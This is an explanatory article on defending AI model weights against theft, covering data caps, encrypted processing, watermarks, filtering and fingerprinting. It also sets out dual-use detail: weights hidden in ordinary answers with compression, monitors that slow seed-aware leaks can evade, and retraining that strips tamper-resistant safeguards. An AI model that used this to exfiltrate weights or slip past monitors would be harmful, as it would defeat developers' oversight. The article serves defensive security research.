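A non-profit task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The protected network has no connection to the outside world, so it would suit a model that a company uses only internally but couldn't hold one while the public was using it.

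Even perfect protection for the weights would not protect a developer's methods, which an employee can give away in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate set of security levels for these methods.

### Caps on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data uses the size of the weights against the thief. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, it leaves in

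8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

If the hardware lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, the same file takes

1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days.

The cap is designed for an attacker who has broken into the servers and must send the file over the network. It does not stop an insider from copying the file to a portable drive.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps on outgoing data. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that legitimate users would barely notice, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. A cap's usefulness depends largely on how much data the model normally sends out. Text answers are small, so the cap can be low, but a video-generating service needs a high cap, which also lets a thief take more data.

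The draft SL5 standard relies on the weights being much larger than anything that needs to leave, and suggests deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers go out. Staff would have to carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several data centres.

Anthropic announced "preliminary" caps in May 2025 as one of more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. It expected the caps to eventually be low enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult.

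Compression makes the 100 days less reassuring. Developers normally compress a model only as far as it still runs well, but a thief can compress it much further and retrain it after the theft to repair the damage. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tried this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), using a model with 1.5 billion weights. They cut each weight from 16 bits to an average of 1.15, then retrained the model on a billion tokens. Its score on a multiple-choice exam fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

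At 1.15 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model takes up 144 gigabytes and takes about 14 days to copy out instead of 100. But a model with seven billion weights did much worse when compressed. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, and to 65.5% at 3 bits, though the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. At 3 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model would still take more than five weeks to copy out.

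Some evidence suggests that bigger models are easier to compress, but Brown and colleagues measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. They did not test how well a very large model answered questions after compression. They also trained a model to resist compression, but this made compression only 3% to 10% more costly.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers, even if the developer both caps and inspects outgoing traffic. For example, when two words would sound equally natural, the server might use one to send a 1 and the other to send a 0. The thief collects the answers through ordinary customer accounts.

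Brown and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

days = (size in bits × compression) ÷ (bits per account per day × accounts × hidden share).

In one example, a thief uses 200,000 accounts to steal a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. If each account receives ten pages of text a day and a tenth of that data is hidden weights, the theft takes 6,000 days. Compressing the model to a thirty-second of its size cuts this to 188 days. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.25% to 83%.

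These assumptions favor the thief. Few criminals could run 200,000 accounts unnoticed, and even the small test model lost about eight points on the exam at close to that level of compression. But if each account also received one image a day, the thief would have the compressed model in under four days.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect data hidden in a model's output. A model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A trusted computer can repeat the calculation with the same seed and check whether the token matches. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic cause some innocent mismatches, but a hidden message causes more mismatches, or ones that those differences are less likely to explain.

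In tests on models with 3 to 30 billion weights, the check limited the thief to using less than 0.5% of the data in one model's answers. The researchers estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days with the check, up from about one. Compressing the weights from 8 bits each to 1.15 would cut that to about a month. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, which would mean either 10,000 or 100 false alarms per million tokens checked.

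False alarms were a serious problem. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) used the 2025 method to build a simple alarm that went off at the first token rated dangerous. It went off within 250 answers on nearly every normal stream of traffic, and it missed one of the two kinds of attack entirely.

Their replacement adds up weak evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

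1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often normal answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. The alarm goes off at 200. If normal traffic stays like the traffic used to set q, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

This monitor caught every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knew the seed and leaked data slowly was harder to catch, and on one of the four models the monitor missed this attack at every speed tested.

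Those slow leaks carried at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking an uncompressed 1-terabyte model would take more than 250 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 10,000. A monitor good enough to protect the weights may therefore still miss the theft of a key that unlocks them.

### Encrypted processing

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the hardware. The developer's system releases the decryption key after the hardware sends cryptographic proof that it is genuine and running approved software. This protects against someone who controls the surrounding computer, such as a dishonest employee of a cloud company.

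RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that hardware protection for model weights was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and makers of commercial AI chips don't promise that their chips will withstand physical tampering. An attacker might also combine several approved operations in a way that leaks the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for stronger hardware protection where existing designs aren't secure enough.

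Encrypted processing doesn't replace caps or checks on the model's answers, because the answers still have to leave in readable form. Developers also can't add the missing features themselves. Chipmakers need years to design them, and cloud companies then have to buy the new chips.

### A separate mark for each recipient

A developer that shares weights with several customers can put a different hidden mark in each copy. If a copy leaks, the developer can use the mark to identify the customer who received it. Meta could have used such marks in 2023, when LLaMA leaked and any of the researchers approved for access might have been responsible.

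The best recent results come from Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. Many large models now consist of small networks called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Liu and colleagues slightly change the weights so that a secret phrase makes the model pick particular experts. Each choice stands for one digit of the customer's code. For an eight-digit code with six possible values per digit, the developer trains 8 × 6 = 48 small add-ons, and can then combine them into 6⁸ = 1,679,616 codes without retraining the model.

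In tests on five models, the method identified the right customer up to 100% of the time with access to the weights, and at least 98.8% of the time with only the model's answers. The researchers report that the mark also survived various attempts to remove it. They assume an attacker who can alter the weights but lacks the resources to train an equivalent model or copy the original's abilities on a large scale. This assumption fits a small company breaking its licence much better than it fits a state.

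Two customers can also average their copies, which blurs both marks. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies models trained jointly by several parties, finds that ordinary marks aren't enough to identify the culprits after such averaging. Codes designed for this problem do better but can use only some of the possible combinations. The Liu team's codes resist averaging by up to a certain number of cooperating customers.

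Studies disagree about how well older marks survive. Many of these marks consist of a secret question with a prearranged answer. *DNF* (2026) reports that after two short rounds of extra training, detection of one such mark, built from natural-sounding questions, fell to 0%, while detection of another, which used rare words, stayed at 100%. The rare-word mark also survived fairly well when the researchers merged the model with another by blending their weights. But *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging quickly erased a version of the same mark.

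The two studies may have used different versions or blended the models differently. Each also introduces its own mark and reports that it does well, so a comparison by someone with no mark to promote would be more convincing.

A mark can also record where and when a thief took the file. Brown and colleagues took a tenth of a second to hide a 128-bit label in one layer of a model, and recovered it perfectly after retraining the model on 1.2 million tokens. That is very light retraining, and they didn't test whether someone could remove the label on purpose.

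Some marks survive distillation, in which another model is trained on the original's answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) marked how a model with three billion weights responded to questions on one subject. The mark could still be identified in a second model when only 5% of its training answers came from that subject. Such marks could help developers prove distillation, which leaves no copied weights to examine.

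### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can also make a copy of a model less useful to criminals by leaving the information they want out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models' other abilities did not suffer.

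The researchers then tested whether an attacker with the weights could teach the model the missing material. The filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool, so filtering protects least against an expert who already has the right documents.

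Hacking is harder to filter out, because much of it is ordinary programming applied to a bad purpose. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement.

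The score also doesn't measure how much of the lost skill someone could restore by retraining the weights, which Moonshot published in November. And criminals lose little from the filter as long as they can download GLM-5.3 for free.

Filtering has an advantage over the other protections for a closed model, because a thief who gets past all of them still ends up with a less dangerous model. But legitimate customers also lose the abilities that filtering removes. Companies that sell to people who defend computer systems therefore have a strong reason to leave hacking skills in their models.

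### Weights that resist retraining

Other researchers have tried to preserve a model's ability to refuse when someone retrains it. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker's retraining while they trained the model, and adjusted the weights to make the attack less effective. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of retraining.

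Qi, Wei and colleagues later re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that fairly modest changes to the retraining could defeat both. Anyone with the weights can keep trying, in private, attacks that the developer didn't think to test, and needs only one to work before sharing the resulting model. Many people are willing to try, as the thousands of uncensored models on hosting sites show.

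These methods may still hinder someone with little skill or computing power. But they do little to protect a file that anyone can download, because one skilled person can defeat them for everyone else.

### Models that a seller can disable

No tested scheme gives a seller a remote off switch for an ordinary copy of a model. Xu and colleagues' trial version of an image classifier comes closest. It contains a backdoor, and the seller can publish the hidden trigger if the buyer doesn't pay. The numbers that turn off the backdoor can also serve as a serial number, which would help the seller recognise a resold copy.

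The seller has to build in the backdoor before delivery, and the buyer has to accept a product with a known weakness. The scheme does not work against a thief who takes the developer's original copy, which has no backdoor.

A real off switch would probably need encrypted processing. The developer could give the buyer an encrypted file and a key that expired after a month, and the copy would stop working unless the developer renewed the key. The chipmaker would have to build the feature, the buyer would have to use only those chips, and the developer would have to run a reliable key-renewal service. The switch would also fail permanently if anyone extracted the weights even once, because the decrypted file would run on any suitable computer.

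Legitimate sellers and corporate customers might agree to these safeguards. Someone selling stolen weights has no way to impose them, and developers who publish their weights do so partly to let people use them without permission.

### Copies already in circulation

Most of these protections have to be in place before anyone gets the file.

| Measure | When the developer must add it | Use against an unprotected copy already out |
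|---|---|---|
| Data caps and encrypted processing | Before the theft | None |
| Mark for each recipient | Before each delivery | None |
| Data filtering | Before training | None |
| Resistance to retraining | Before release | None |
| Hidden trigger | Before delivery | None |
| Fingerprint from the model's own traits | At any time, if the developer still has the original | Can identify the copy but not disable it |

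RAND notes in its report that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. Identifying copies can still be useful. An ordinary checksum no longer matches after someone changes a single weight, but a good model fingerprint should survive retraining, compression and merging.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, fingerprint a model by how it processes a fixed set of questions. They measure how much the model's internal values change at each layer and how far they are by then from their starting point. They report that the fingerprint distinguished related models from unrelated ones even after fine-tuning, merging and deliberate attempts to disguise the copy. An investigator needs the suspect model's weights, because these measurements can't be made from its answers alone.

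Tang and colleagues also found that an older fingerprinting method can wrongly flag unrelated models as related. Under that method, a similarity score below 0.5 is a sign that two models are unrelated, but in a test on 14 models, every unrelated pair scored above 0.5. Even after the researchers corrected a statistical bias, one model scored as more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own version trained to follow instructions (0.674). Models trained on similar text seem to develop similar internal patterns.

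Each of the Tang team's fingerprints takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, so fingerprints for all 3.27 million public model pages on Hugging Face would fit in about a terabyte. But at a hypothetical false-match rate of one in 1,000, checking every page against one stolen model would wrongly flag about 3,270 pages, so a host would need a second check before removing anything.

A true match shows which model a file came from, but not whether the uploader had a right to share it. A match is usually enough to justify taking down a stolen closed model, but not an openly licensed one such as WizardLM 2.

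An investigator can use a fingerprint to show that a company's supposedly original product is a renamed copy, and a mark unique to each recipient's copy to work out where a leak began. Neither proves who leaked the model, since a hacker could have stolen the file from an innocent customer. Both methods require either the suspect's file or a way to query the model, and an investigator will have neither if someone runs a stolen model on their own computer and keeps the outputs private.
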